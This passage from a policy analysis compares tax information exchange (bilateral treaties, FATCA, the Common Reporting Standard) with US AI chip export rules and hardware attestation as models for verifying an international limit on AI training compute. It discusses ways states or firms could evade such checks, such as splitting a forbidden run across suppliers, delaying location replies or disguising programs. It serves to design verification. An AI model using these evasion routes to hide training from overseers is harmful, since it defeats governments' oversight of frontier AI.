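China would still have to assume that anything a British team saw would reach Washington. It could accept this while the United States was a member with a right to the same record. If the United States withdrew, China would face the choice Russia faced in 2021, and a British promise not to share the evidence would be very hard to verify.

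## From bilateral tax treaties to multilateral exchange of information

Tax authorities exchange data through a far larger network than the CFE or Open Skies members had, and each still has some choice over which governments receive its data. This arrangement followed decades of separate treaties between pairs of countries. Governments have signed more than 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, up from about 2,000 in the older count mentioned earlier. Most of these treaties stop two countries from taxing the same income twice, and they usually also let each tax authority ask the other for information. From the late 1990s, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, promoted such requests as a way to catch people hiding money abroad.

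### Requests that needed a suspect

French banks reported the interest on French households' savings to the French tax authority, but Swiss banks did not. Under a 2009 treaty amendment, France could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer only if it already had well-documented grounds for suspicion. It could not ask for a list of French residents with Swiss accounts. Countries without a full tax treaty could sign a shorter information exchange agreement, which had the same restriction.

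*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an official count of 894 American requests for information under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, or about two per treaty each year. In 2008, one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Governments now make many more requests. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) reports that 39 jurisdictions (states, and territories with their own tax systems, such as Jersey) received more than 18,000 requests in 2023 and 2024 and answered 84 per cent of them within six months. Requests work well for confirming a suspicion but poorly for finding a tax evader nobody suspects. Challenge inspections of undeclared data centres would have the same weakness, because the inspecting state would first need a reason to suspect a particular site.

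### Deposits that moved to other havens

In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions. The OECD named 42 havens that fell short of its standard and said that each could comply by signing 12 treaties. Within five days, all of them had promised to do so, and havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Almost a third of that year's treaties were between havens and did nothing for the countries losing tax revenue.

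The target of 12 was also very low. Johannesen and Zucman count 52 havens and about 220 possible partners, so a full network would need around 11,000 treaties. Twelve treaties per haven would make at most 624, less than 6 per cent of that.

Johannesen and Zucman measured the treaties' effect using confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements on how much money residents of each country held in 13 havens, quarterly from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They compared pairs of countries and havens that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, allowing for lasting differences between pairs and for trends that affected all of them. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. Johannesen and Zucman assume that tax evaders owned half of the money, which would mean that the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 per cent.

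Most of this money does not seem to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2 per cent in each haven that had no treaty with France, and did not rise in havens that had one. Deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

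Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties. This makes it less likely that the havens that signed were losing business for some other reason. The evidence that money moved between havens is weaker than the evidence that it left the havens that signed, because the effect on movement between havens disappeared when the economists allowed for yearly changes specific to each country and each haven. Many evaders also hold accounts through shell companies, which hide the owner's home country from the data. But the steady total of deposits and the differences between havens both suggest that money moved from one haven to another.

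The treaties therefore gave each haven a reason to sign as few as it could. As other havens signed, those that stayed out attracted more customers. A state that hosts AI data centres could gain in the same way by being the last to accept a training limit. Johannesen and Zucman recommend a single comprehensive agreement, so that depositors have no haven left to move their money to.

### FATCA and the American hub

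The United States took a different approach in 2010, when Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The law requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts every year. A bank that refuses loses 30 per cent of certain payments it receives from the United States, a loss few international banks could accept. Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws, so the United States signed agreements with more than 100 governments. Under the most common type of agreement, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the data to the United States.

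FATCA created a hub-and-spoke arrangement quickly because the United States, as the hub, controlled something everyone needed. American chip licences give the United States similar leverage over countries that want AI data centres. But FATCA gave other governments no information about one another, so a Swiss report to the United States did not help France find French money in Switzerland.

The United States' partners also receive less information than they provide. The United States currently tells them about interest paid to their residents but not about account balances, which they report to it. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), some of the agreements acknowledge that the United States needs to reach an equivalent level of exchange and include a political commitment to support the necessary laws.

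### One standard, activated pair by pair

Once banks had built systems to report on American customers, other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The OECD and the G20 countries developed the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in 2014, borrowing heavily from FATCA. The CRS sets out which accounts banks must check, how they decide where a customer is resident for tax, and what they report. A bank can use one set of checks for all its foreign customers, however many countries take part.

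The standard still needs a legal agreement between the governments exchanging the data. Most use the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, which works in five steps:

1. A country joins an older convention on mutual assistance in tax matters and passes a law requiring its banks to follow the CRS.
2. It signs the agreement and tells the OECD secretariat what laws, encryption and data safeguards it has. It can also register as a country that sends data without receiving any.
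3. It gives the secretariat a list of the partners it wants.
4. The agreement takes effect between two countries once each has listed the other and both have met the remaining conditions.
5. Each then sends its data within nine months of the end of the calendar year, in a single XML format. The data include names, taxpayer numbers, account balances and income.

If India lists the UAE but the UAE does not list India, neither has any obligation to the other under the agreement. All participants send their files through a Common Transmission System, so a new pair does not have to build its own link.

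A country can also stop exchanging information with one partner and continue with the others. It can suspend exchange immediately for significant non-compliance, such as failing to protect data, or end the relationship with about a year's notice. The signatories share the secretariat's costs equally, with exemptions for some countries.

Jurisdictions are less free to choose their partners than the text suggests. About 100 of them promised in 2014 to exchange data with every "interested appropriate partner", meaning any jurisdiction that wanted the data and met the standards for protecting it. Without that promise, a tax haven could have listed a dozen harmless partners, much as havens did in 2009. Two states must also list each other to be matched, so if ten states each listed 80 per cent of the others at random, only 64 per cent of the pairs would match, or about 29 of the 45.

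### The size of the network

The network has grown steadily since the first exchanges in 2017. The OECD publishes the number of partners to which each jurisdiction sent data:

| Sender | Partners in 2018 | Partners in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 52 | 81 |
| India | 60 | 87 |
| Russia | 50 | No data since 2021 |
| Saudi Arabia | 56 | 85 |
| Switzerland | 36 | 83 |
| United Arab Emirates | 43 | 81 |
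| United Kingdom | 62 | 88 |

The OECD's figures for 2025 add up to about 8,700 one-way relationships, including some in which the sender had no accounts to report. Even if each could be paired with one in the opposite direction, governments would have needed more than 4,300 bilateral agreements to create the same network.

The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reports that 116 jurisdictions had started exchanging financial account information automatically by December 2025. In 2024, automatic exchange covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. By comparison, tax authorities requested information on at least 32,000 taxpayers that year.

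Poorer countries have a good reason to join, because they receive much more data than they send and can use it to collect tax. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that in 2024 developing countries sent data on accounts worth €440 billion and received data on accounts worth €2.7 trillion. The OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* counts 54 developing countries among the 129 jurisdictions committed to the system, and 41 of those 54 have started. A small AI host would get no comparable income from a list of American and Chinese data centres, so the two powers would have to offer it something else.

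Governments have reused the pairwise model for other kinds of tax data. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* lists exchange relationships under five agreements, including ones for digital platforms, crypto-assets and the global minimum tax on companies. A country can choose different partners under each. Switzerland sent bank data to 83 partners in 2025. *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the Swiss government approved 57 partners for crypto-asset data on 25 November 2026. Exchanges can begin in 2028 with the partners that ask for the data and meet the OECD's standards.

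### Reviews of secrecy and enforcement

A tax authority that sends bank data abroad has to trust the recipient not to leak it or use it against political opponents. The Global Forum, a body of more than 170 members that monitors tax transparency, organises one assessment of a country's safeguards for all of its partners. Having every pair check each other's computers and laws would bring back much of the work that the common agreement saves. The Forum checks a country's safeguards before the country receives data and again afterwards. A country with serious problems must fix them before it can receive or keep receiving data. Curaçao, which sent data to 78 partners in 2024, suspended its exchanges in 2025 while it reviewed its safeguards.

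The Global Forum also reviews whether members make their banks report properly. It found that 97 per cent of the 118 jurisdictions it assessed had laws fully or substantially in line with the standard. Its ratings for enforcement were lower, with 68 of 108 jurisdictions on track, 19 partially compliant and 21 non-compliant. States in an AI verification agreement should expect a similar gap, since a government could pass a law requiring companies to register their chips long before it had officials able to check the register.

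### Changing many treaties at once

The 3,000 bilateral treaties had other weaknesses that a common standard for exchanging data did not correct, such as rules that multinational companies used to avoid tax. Renegotiating each treaty could have taken decades, so in 2016 governments finished a convention that amends existing treaties. It entered into force in 2018, and more than 100 jurisdictions have joined. Each government lists the treaties it wants to change, and the convention modifies a treaty only if both parties have listed it. Some of the convention's rules against treaty abuse are compulsory, while others apply only where the two parties have made compatible choices.

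States with a network of bilateral AI agreements could use a convention of this kind to lower their FLOP limit in one negotiation, although a state that disliked the new limit could still leave some of its agreements off its list.

Even a common standard can be slow to change. The OECD finished an update to the CRS in 2023, but the first exchanges under it are due in 2027. Of 124 jurisdictions, 84 plan to meet that date and the other 40 want between one and three more years. At the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI assumes, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about 80-fold between 2023 and 2027. An AI agreement could not wait that long for each member to change its laws, so it would have to let a committee adjust its compute limit.

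### Deposits after the common standard

Later studies suggest that automatic exchange reduced the money held in havens. Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020 that the CRS cut foreign deposits in havens by 11.5 per cent. A 2019 working paper by three OECD economists put the reduction at 22 per cent. Johannesen and Zucman's estimate for the earlier treaties was almost the same as the first figure and half the second. All of these estimates rely mainly on bank deposits, although wealthy people keep much of their offshore money in shares and bonds.

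Some of the money moved to places or assets that the standard did not cover. Casi, Spengel and Stage found signs that the United States, which has not adopted the CRS, was attracting deposits. Bomare and Le Guern Herry studied foreign-owned property in Britain and estimated that about a quarter of the money leaving havens because of the CRS went into real estate, which banks do not report. AI developers could similarly look for hardware that falls outside the agreement's definition of a chip.

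The United States is missing from the OECD's table of jurisdictions that exchange data under the CRS and from Britain's 2026 list of 119 partners, reproduced in Legit.ng's *UK Publishes Names of 119 Countries Eligible For Automatic Financial Information Exchange* (2026). FATCA already gives the United States most of what it would gain from joining the CRS, so it has little reason to accept full reciprocity. It has also stayed out of the United Nations talks on a new tax convention since February 2025, according to *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, a statement from the campaign network Eurodad.

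This history suggests that the order in which states build an AI verification system matters. If the United States first obtained access to Emirati and Indian data centres through individual chip deals, it would have little reason to later join a common system and open its own sites. Third states that want equal terms would do better to ask for them while the United States still needs their agreement.

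### An AI standard with a choice of partners

States that develop AI could copy the legal design fairly closely. They could write one text that defines which chips and sites to declare, specifies the format and sets up a secure channel. Each state would then list the partners it is willing to exchange data with.

This would suit India, which could activate the agreement with Britain and the United States and leave China off its list. A dispute between two members would not stop the others from cooperating, whereas the dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped Open Skies flights in 2018. This arrangement might also make Taiwan's status easier to handle. Britain's list of tax partners includes both China and Taiwan, although Taiwan does not appear in the OECD's table. China did not have to approve Taiwan as Britain's partner to exchange data with Britain.

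Pairwise activation is less useful when the missing pair is the one that most needs verification. India and China might leave each other out because each fears what the other is training. Tax authorities dealt with this problem by promising to accept every suitable partner that asked. India would probably refuse to promise this for China, and China might refuse for some American allies.

A common text also saves much less money when verification involves visits. A tax authority can send the same kind of file to an eightieth partner for almost nothing, but an eightieth team of inspectors needs almost as many escorts as the first. If a common standard halved the yearly cost of each pair in the earlier illustrative model, the break-even point with an inspectorate would move only from 10 states to 15. The design therefore suits chip registers and notices of large training runs better than on-site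 inspections.

### Reports from banks and from data centres

The tax system depends on reports from banks, which have little reason to protect state secrets. A bank may want to please a rich client, but it risks a penalty if it hides an account, and its government usually gains nothing from the false report. By contrast, a data centre's operator may be owned by its government or work for its armed forces. If the government had secretly ordered a forbidden training run, it could also approve the operator's false declaration.

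Tax officials can also check a foreign report against their own records. France can compare a Swiss bank's figures with the customer's French tax return, then question the customer, who lives in France. China would have nothing similar to compare with a report of a training run in the UAE, unless it had inspectors there or good intelligence.

An AI agreement can tolerate far fewer mistakes than tax information exchange can. If banks failed to report 1 per cent of the accounts now exchanged, 1.7 million accounts would be missing, but the rest would still help governments collect a great deal of tax. An AI agreement that covered 39 of 40 frontier-scale sites would have better coverage than many tax authorities achieve, but the fortieth site might be enough for a forbidden training run. Unlike a tax error, a false report about AI training could threaten security and end the agreement.

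Annual reports would also arrive too late. A 90-day training run that began on 1 January 2028 would end in March, but under the tax calendar the report on it might not arrive until September 2029. A tax authority can still collect unpaid tax after 18 months, with interest, but by then a developer could have copied the finished model to many other computers.

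## US chip export agreements as a system of verification

The United States already gathers information about who uses AI chips in other countries without needing a treaty. Almost all the best chips are American designs whose sale the US government can block, so foreign buyers accept its conditions. These export controls are the closest thing to a working hub-and-spoke arrangement for AI. As under FATCA, partners send the United States much more information than they get back.

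### From licence application to loss of supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the chip export controls. To ship 35,000 Nvidia chips to a country for which BIS requires a licence, for example, a supplier applies online, names the buyer and the users, and explains how they will use the chips. The supplier must also state the shipment's total processing performance (TPP), according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. BIS consults other departments, then refuses the application, approves it, or approves it with conditions such as security measures or regular reports.

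Private companies do most of the checking after that. The supplier screens the buyer, and a data centre screens the customers who rent its chips. BIS can also carry out end-use checks, in which officials visit a site before BIS grants a licence, or after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can start restricting a company if the host government prevents a visit for 60 days. After another 60 days it can put the company on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. China has allowed some of these visits since 2004, with its own commerce ministry taking part.

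BIS can also withdraw a permission when nobody has broken a rule. In August 2025, according to its *News and Updates*, BIS ended a standing permission that let a few foreign companies bring American equipment into their chip factories in China. The companies had 120 days to get licences, which BIS intended to grant for existing production but not for expansion. It called the permission a loophole and did not accuse the companies of misusing it. The threat of losing supply gives a government good reason to obey American conditions only if obeying them keeps the supply coming, and a Gulf government could reasonably doubt that it would.

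### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions and restrictions that depended on which of three tiers a country was in. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 partners in the top tier, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, which could import chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none. The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Each middle-tier country could import about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

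Companies could exceed these caps by becoming validated end users, a status that BIS had opened to data centres in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). To qualify, they needed strong physical, cyber and personnel security, no ties to restricted military or intelligence bodies, and a record of obeying export law or a credible plan to do so. They also had to report to BIS and accept visits from American officials. A validated company from a middle-tier country could import more than six times its country's cap. American and allied companies could build in many countries under one authorisation, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their advanced chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. For example, a company with a million chips could have put at most 70,000 in the UAE.

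If BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, it would have had fairly good information about large clusters in most countries outside China. But the rule's country tiers were unpopular. They put Poland below Germany, its partner in NATO and the European Union, and India below 18 other countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Licences for G42 and Humain

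The Trump administration turned to individual deals, and that same month it agreed an AI partnership with the UAE that included a preliminary figure of up to 500,000 chips a year. In November 2025 it approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The earlier example of a 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP run used the same number of chips, so either company's allowance would be enough to exceed a 10²⁶ FLOP limit within 90 days.

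The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its statement gives no details, so other governments can't tell from it whether American officials may enter the buildings, how often the companies must report, or whether they must disclose anything about what they train. G42 has a compliance programme for American chips called the Regulated Technology Environment, and its 2024 deal with Microsoft came with binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. These may be strict, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say about them. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first chips under the partnership arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

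In March 2026 American officials drafted a more general rule that would have required assurances from the buyer's government and site visits for larger clusters. Another state could have assessed these standard terms more easily than a private licence, but the administration withdrew the draft. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule.

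### Chips for the UAE without individual licences

By then BIS had removed the licence requirement for many buyers in the UAE. The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced chips without a licence. It also covers G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone who will use the chips must be on the approved list. Other companies can ask to join it, and the Commerce Secretary must consider their ability to comply and their past record, and decide within 30 days.

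Without a licence application, BIS loses its usual chance to review a sale and attach conditions. It expected about 50 fewer applications a year, saving an estimated 25 hours of paperwork. Suppliers must still keep records, and approval does not override restrictions on dangerous uses and users. The July rule sets no limit on what G42 may train. Conditions in the 2025 licence would normally still apply to chips shipped under it, but new chips no longer need that licence.

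G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects G42 and Core42 to become American companies or reapply by then. If G42 became an American company, a US–China agreement that applied to companies by nationality would cover its chips in Abu Dhabi, and China could hold the United States responsible for them.

| Arrangement | Conditions made public | Position in early December 2026 |
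|---|---|---|
| Validated data centres, 2024 | Security standards, no restricted military ties, reports and visits | Rescinded |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Country tiers, import caps, limits on where companies could put chips | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| G42 and Humain approvals, November 2025 | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" | G42 no longer needs the licence for new chips, while the July rule did not cover Humain |
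| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Independent testing in the United States, customer screening by the buyer | In force |
| UAE list, July 2026 | Approved users only, record-keeping, no prohibited uses | In force, with G42's place expiring in April 2027 |

The United States can treat buyers very differently. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the H200's performance and security before a company can sell it to China. G42, by contrast, can import much more powerful chips with fewer published conditions.

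### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The next rule was mainly about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS (2026) says that the rule took effect on publication on 19 November and is meant to prevent data centres in third countries from getting around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS takes comments and may still change it.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran, access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, exceed the threshold.

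| Amount of computing | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 million | 1 |
| Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for one buyer | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
| 35,000 GB300s, as approved for G42 | 1.9 billion | 158 |
| H100s needed to repeat Grok 4's run in 100 days | 2.3 billion | 191 |
| Colossus 2, counted as H100s | 23 billion | 1,946 |

At the chip speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and about 52 years to repeat Grok 4's run. The threshold is therefore much too low to identify frontier training, but it makes it hard for a Chinese company to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. To match Grok 4's 145,000 H100s without exceeding the threshold at any site, the company would need space in 192 data centres. If it then connected the sites to train one model, they would count together as linked data centres.

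TPP is also an imperfect measure of training capacity. A B300 has the TPP of 3.4 H100s, but in the earlier example it trained only 2.5 times as fast as one H100. The figures differ because BIS calculates TPP using whichever number of bits per operation gives the highest result, and the B300 is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. An AI agreement that copied TPP would somewhat overstate how much training such chips could do.

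### Checks on customers' customers

The November rule makes chip suppliers check the customers of their customers. A company selling servers to a Malaysian data centre should obtain the data centre's own customer checks, which must cover who owns each customer, and be able to show them to BIS. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Baker and colleagues suggested that refusing a check under an AI agreement could count as a violation, and this presumption has much the same effect.

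The supplier must also check whether the company that signs the rental contract is working for another company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a licence may be needed if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company. The rule also applies to chips already installed, because BIS treats taking on a large new Chinese tenant as a transfer that needs permission. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* summarises earlier BIS guidance, under which genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips.

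BIS also says that, since 2023, a supplier has needed a licence if a Chinese company will use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had already told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. It also reports that B300s, which Nvidia may not sell to China, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. The effectiveness of a supplier's requirements depends on how well it can find out whether customers follow them.

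There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose videos on social media. A company could train a model on its cluster and claim that the cluster only ranked videos, and customer records alone would not be enough to detect this.

### Five more countries and an exemption for American firms

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. BIS considers each application separately and weighs the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. Companies with American headquarters don't need these licences if their suppliers report to BIS every month. WilmerHale points out that this exemption doesn't cover the rule on remote access, so an American data centre in Johor must still get permission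 before it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

The monthly reports would be useful in a chip register. According to National Law Review (2026), they list the parties and their ultimate parents, as well as the destination, product, quantity, TPP and date. They are due on the first business day of the next month. A chip delivered in the first week of March would therefore appear in BIS's records by early April, whereas a tax authority might wait 18 months for information on a foreign account. But the reports record only deliveries, so they would not reveal a forbidden run that a cluster starts a year after its last delivery.

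The November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. This removed the country tiers, the special status for data centres that involved visits by American officials, and a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The weight control was one of the few parts of the American system that depended on the size of a training run.

Many likely AI hosts are now outside the licensing system unless they deal with Chinese or other restricted customers. Katten notes that data centres in Europe can generally keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, and most buyers in Britain and India are in a similar position. The November rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have not left the country. As far as this rule is concerned, a Chinese company could rent chips in Texas without the licence required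 to rent them in Malaysia.

### Officers, visits and penalties

BIS has few people to check compliance in person. In the early 2020s it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia. With help from embassy staff and visiting agents, it completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to machine tools. Richardson and colleagues counted 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Visiting each one once a year would take up at least half of those checks. Even if BIS has since doubled its staff abroad, it could not monitor many data centres closely.

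An end-use check is also a poor way to verify compliance with a training limit. An officer with a list of serial numbers can determine whether chips are missing, but not what they computed last month. To detect chips that leave a site between visits, BIS relies mostly on tips and paperwork, since it has no general system of devices that report chips' locations.

BIS usually punishes violations years after they happen. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, about $252 million for illegal shipments to China in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. In July 2025 BIS penalised Cadence, which makes chip-design software, for selling tools to a Chinese military university under an alias between 2015 and 2020. Such fines may well deter large companies that need to keep trading with the United States. They would do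 less to deter a government that wanted one powerful model and could finish training it in 90 days.

Third states can do part of the verification themselves. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Under the November rule, the United States could impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion, so Malaysia has a strong reason to follow through. The disclosure records would also remain useful if American policy changed again.

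### One-way evidence for a US–China agreement

The United States can add a partner with very little effort. BIS brought in five countries with one rule, without having to negotiate a treaty with any of them. By contrast, five states joining a full pairwise network of ten would need 60 new agreements. Suppliers and data centres also pay for much of the checking, although BIS has to review their applications and reports.

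The United States could use this leverage to enforce the hardware rule described earlier, and could also require buyers to keep logs and admit inspectors. This would be much easier to arrange with Humain, which still needs licences, than with a British company that can buy without one. To cover all hosts, Washington would need to bring back something like the worldwide licence requirement in the Diffusion Rule, and Poland and India would probably object again.

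The current controls serve purposes other than verification. The Commerce Department said the Gulf approvals would promote American "AI dominance". BIS gave the UAE better terms partly for its help in a recent American military operation, and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American officials would be more lenient with a valued military partner, although none of this proves that they overlook violations.

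China also receives none of the evidence. American law generally keeps export licensing information confidential, so China can't see what G42 reports about its chips. Washington could offer China a monthly summary of chip deliveries by country and site, without product prices or customer names. China could compare the summary with satellite images and its own intelligence. It still couldn't check a claim that no forbidden run had taken place, and third states would have no evidence about the United States.

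### A second hub around Chinese chips

China could build a similar system around its own chips. If Huawei supplied a data centre in Kazakhstan, for example, China could make reports and visits a condition of the sale. China now has too few chips to gain much leverage this way. Even half of Huawei's estimated production in 2026 would only roughly match what the United States approved for G42 and Humain together.

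The United States is also trying to prevent a second hub from forming. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, which leaves them more dependent on domestic production. These measures protect American leverage for now but give China another reason to expand its factories.

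As Chinese production grows, third states will find it easier to refuse American conditions. If G42 could replace most of its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, the threat of losing American supplies would matter much less. The replacements could be worse, since a government that wanted a forbidden model could compensate with more chips and electricity. Switching software and equipment would take time and money, so American leverage would probably decline gradually.

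The United States and China could also agree to work together as supply hubs. Each government would put the same training limit and reporting duties into its export licences and share the reports with the other. They would have to combine their records for each customer. Otherwise a company could buy enough Nvidia chips for half of a forbidden training run and enough Huawei chips for the other half, train the two parts of the model separately, and appear to each supplier to be within the limit.

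## Hardware attestation and the cost of adding a partner

Most of the evidence in the American export control system comes from companies' paperwork, and other governments rarely see it. With attestation, chips or devices sign statements about themselves, and several governments could check the same statements if they trusted the signing hardware.

### How a chip signs a statement

Suppose a server in Geneva needs to know what software a chip in Abu Dhabi is running.

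1. The manufacturer has already fixed a secret key in the chip and published a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip then measures its own state by computing a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together with its secret key.
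4. The server checks the signature with the public key and compares the hash with that of the software the operator declared. The random number stops the operator from sending an old answer again.

Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a joint computation without showing each other their data. Harack and colleagues give Nvidia's H100 as an example. Secure hardware is generally much weaker against skilled attackers who have physical access to the chip, as a government hosting the data centre could.

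### Location from signal delay

A chip can't simply report its GPS position. Operators can fake GPS signals, which often don't reach inside data centres anyway, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Instead, "landmark" servers in known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

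distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. An operator could make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may have been busy, but repeated slow replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

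Using several landmarks can narrow the area, although *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats combining their estimates as a technical challenge. The method works well for showing that a chip isn't in a distant country, but poorly for distinguishing between neighbouring countries. It probably couldn't distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Singapore, which would matter if Malaysia had joined an agreement and Singapore had not.

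Someone who extracted a chip's key could use a decoy in Johor to respond to location checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to identify chips without using the key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model, so when all the parts of a chip try to update a shared counter at once, the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Tee and Happel ran their program 20 times on each of 24 rented Nvidia H200s. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time.

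Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that these fingerprints survive transport or changes in temperature, or that they can tell thousands of chips apart. Timing is also a difficulty, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A cheater who made the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km, measured along a fibre cable.

### What ran, and which chips were connected

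A hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Suppose G42 declares that a cluster served a chatbot throughout March. The chips' signed log would contain hashes of the program and the model, which commit G42 to one account of what ran. G42 could later submit the program and model to a computer that both sides trust, which would check them against the log and repeat a sample of the work. The hardest part is working out what a program did when its author has tried to disguise it, and Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved.

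A chip could also measure its links to other chips and sign the result. These links determine whether the chips can train one model together. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) covers such certificates for rented chips. A certificate could show that a link exists, but proving that there are no other links would be harder, because an operator could plug in another cable after the test. Inspectors would still need to look at the cables or control the equipment that the data passes through.

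### Separate devices and a shared data centre

Harack and colleagues expect that chips with a new security feature would take several years to make up a meaningful part of the world's AI compute. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

A separate device beside the chips could be much simpler. Older factories could make it while engineers from both sides watched. It would sit in the network and compute a hash of all the data passing between groups of chips, so the checking state wouldn't have to rely on records produced by the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the strongest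 versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years for a similar device seems more realistic.

The checking state still needs somewhere to examine the code and data behind the hashes. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, guard and monitor. An American developer would send its model and training records in encrypted form, and China would send its tests, which it could also keep partly secret. The computers would confirm that the records match the earlier hashes, run the tests and release only the results. Equipment and data could enter or leave only with both sides' consent, and each side might keep the right to wipe the memory if it feared an attack.

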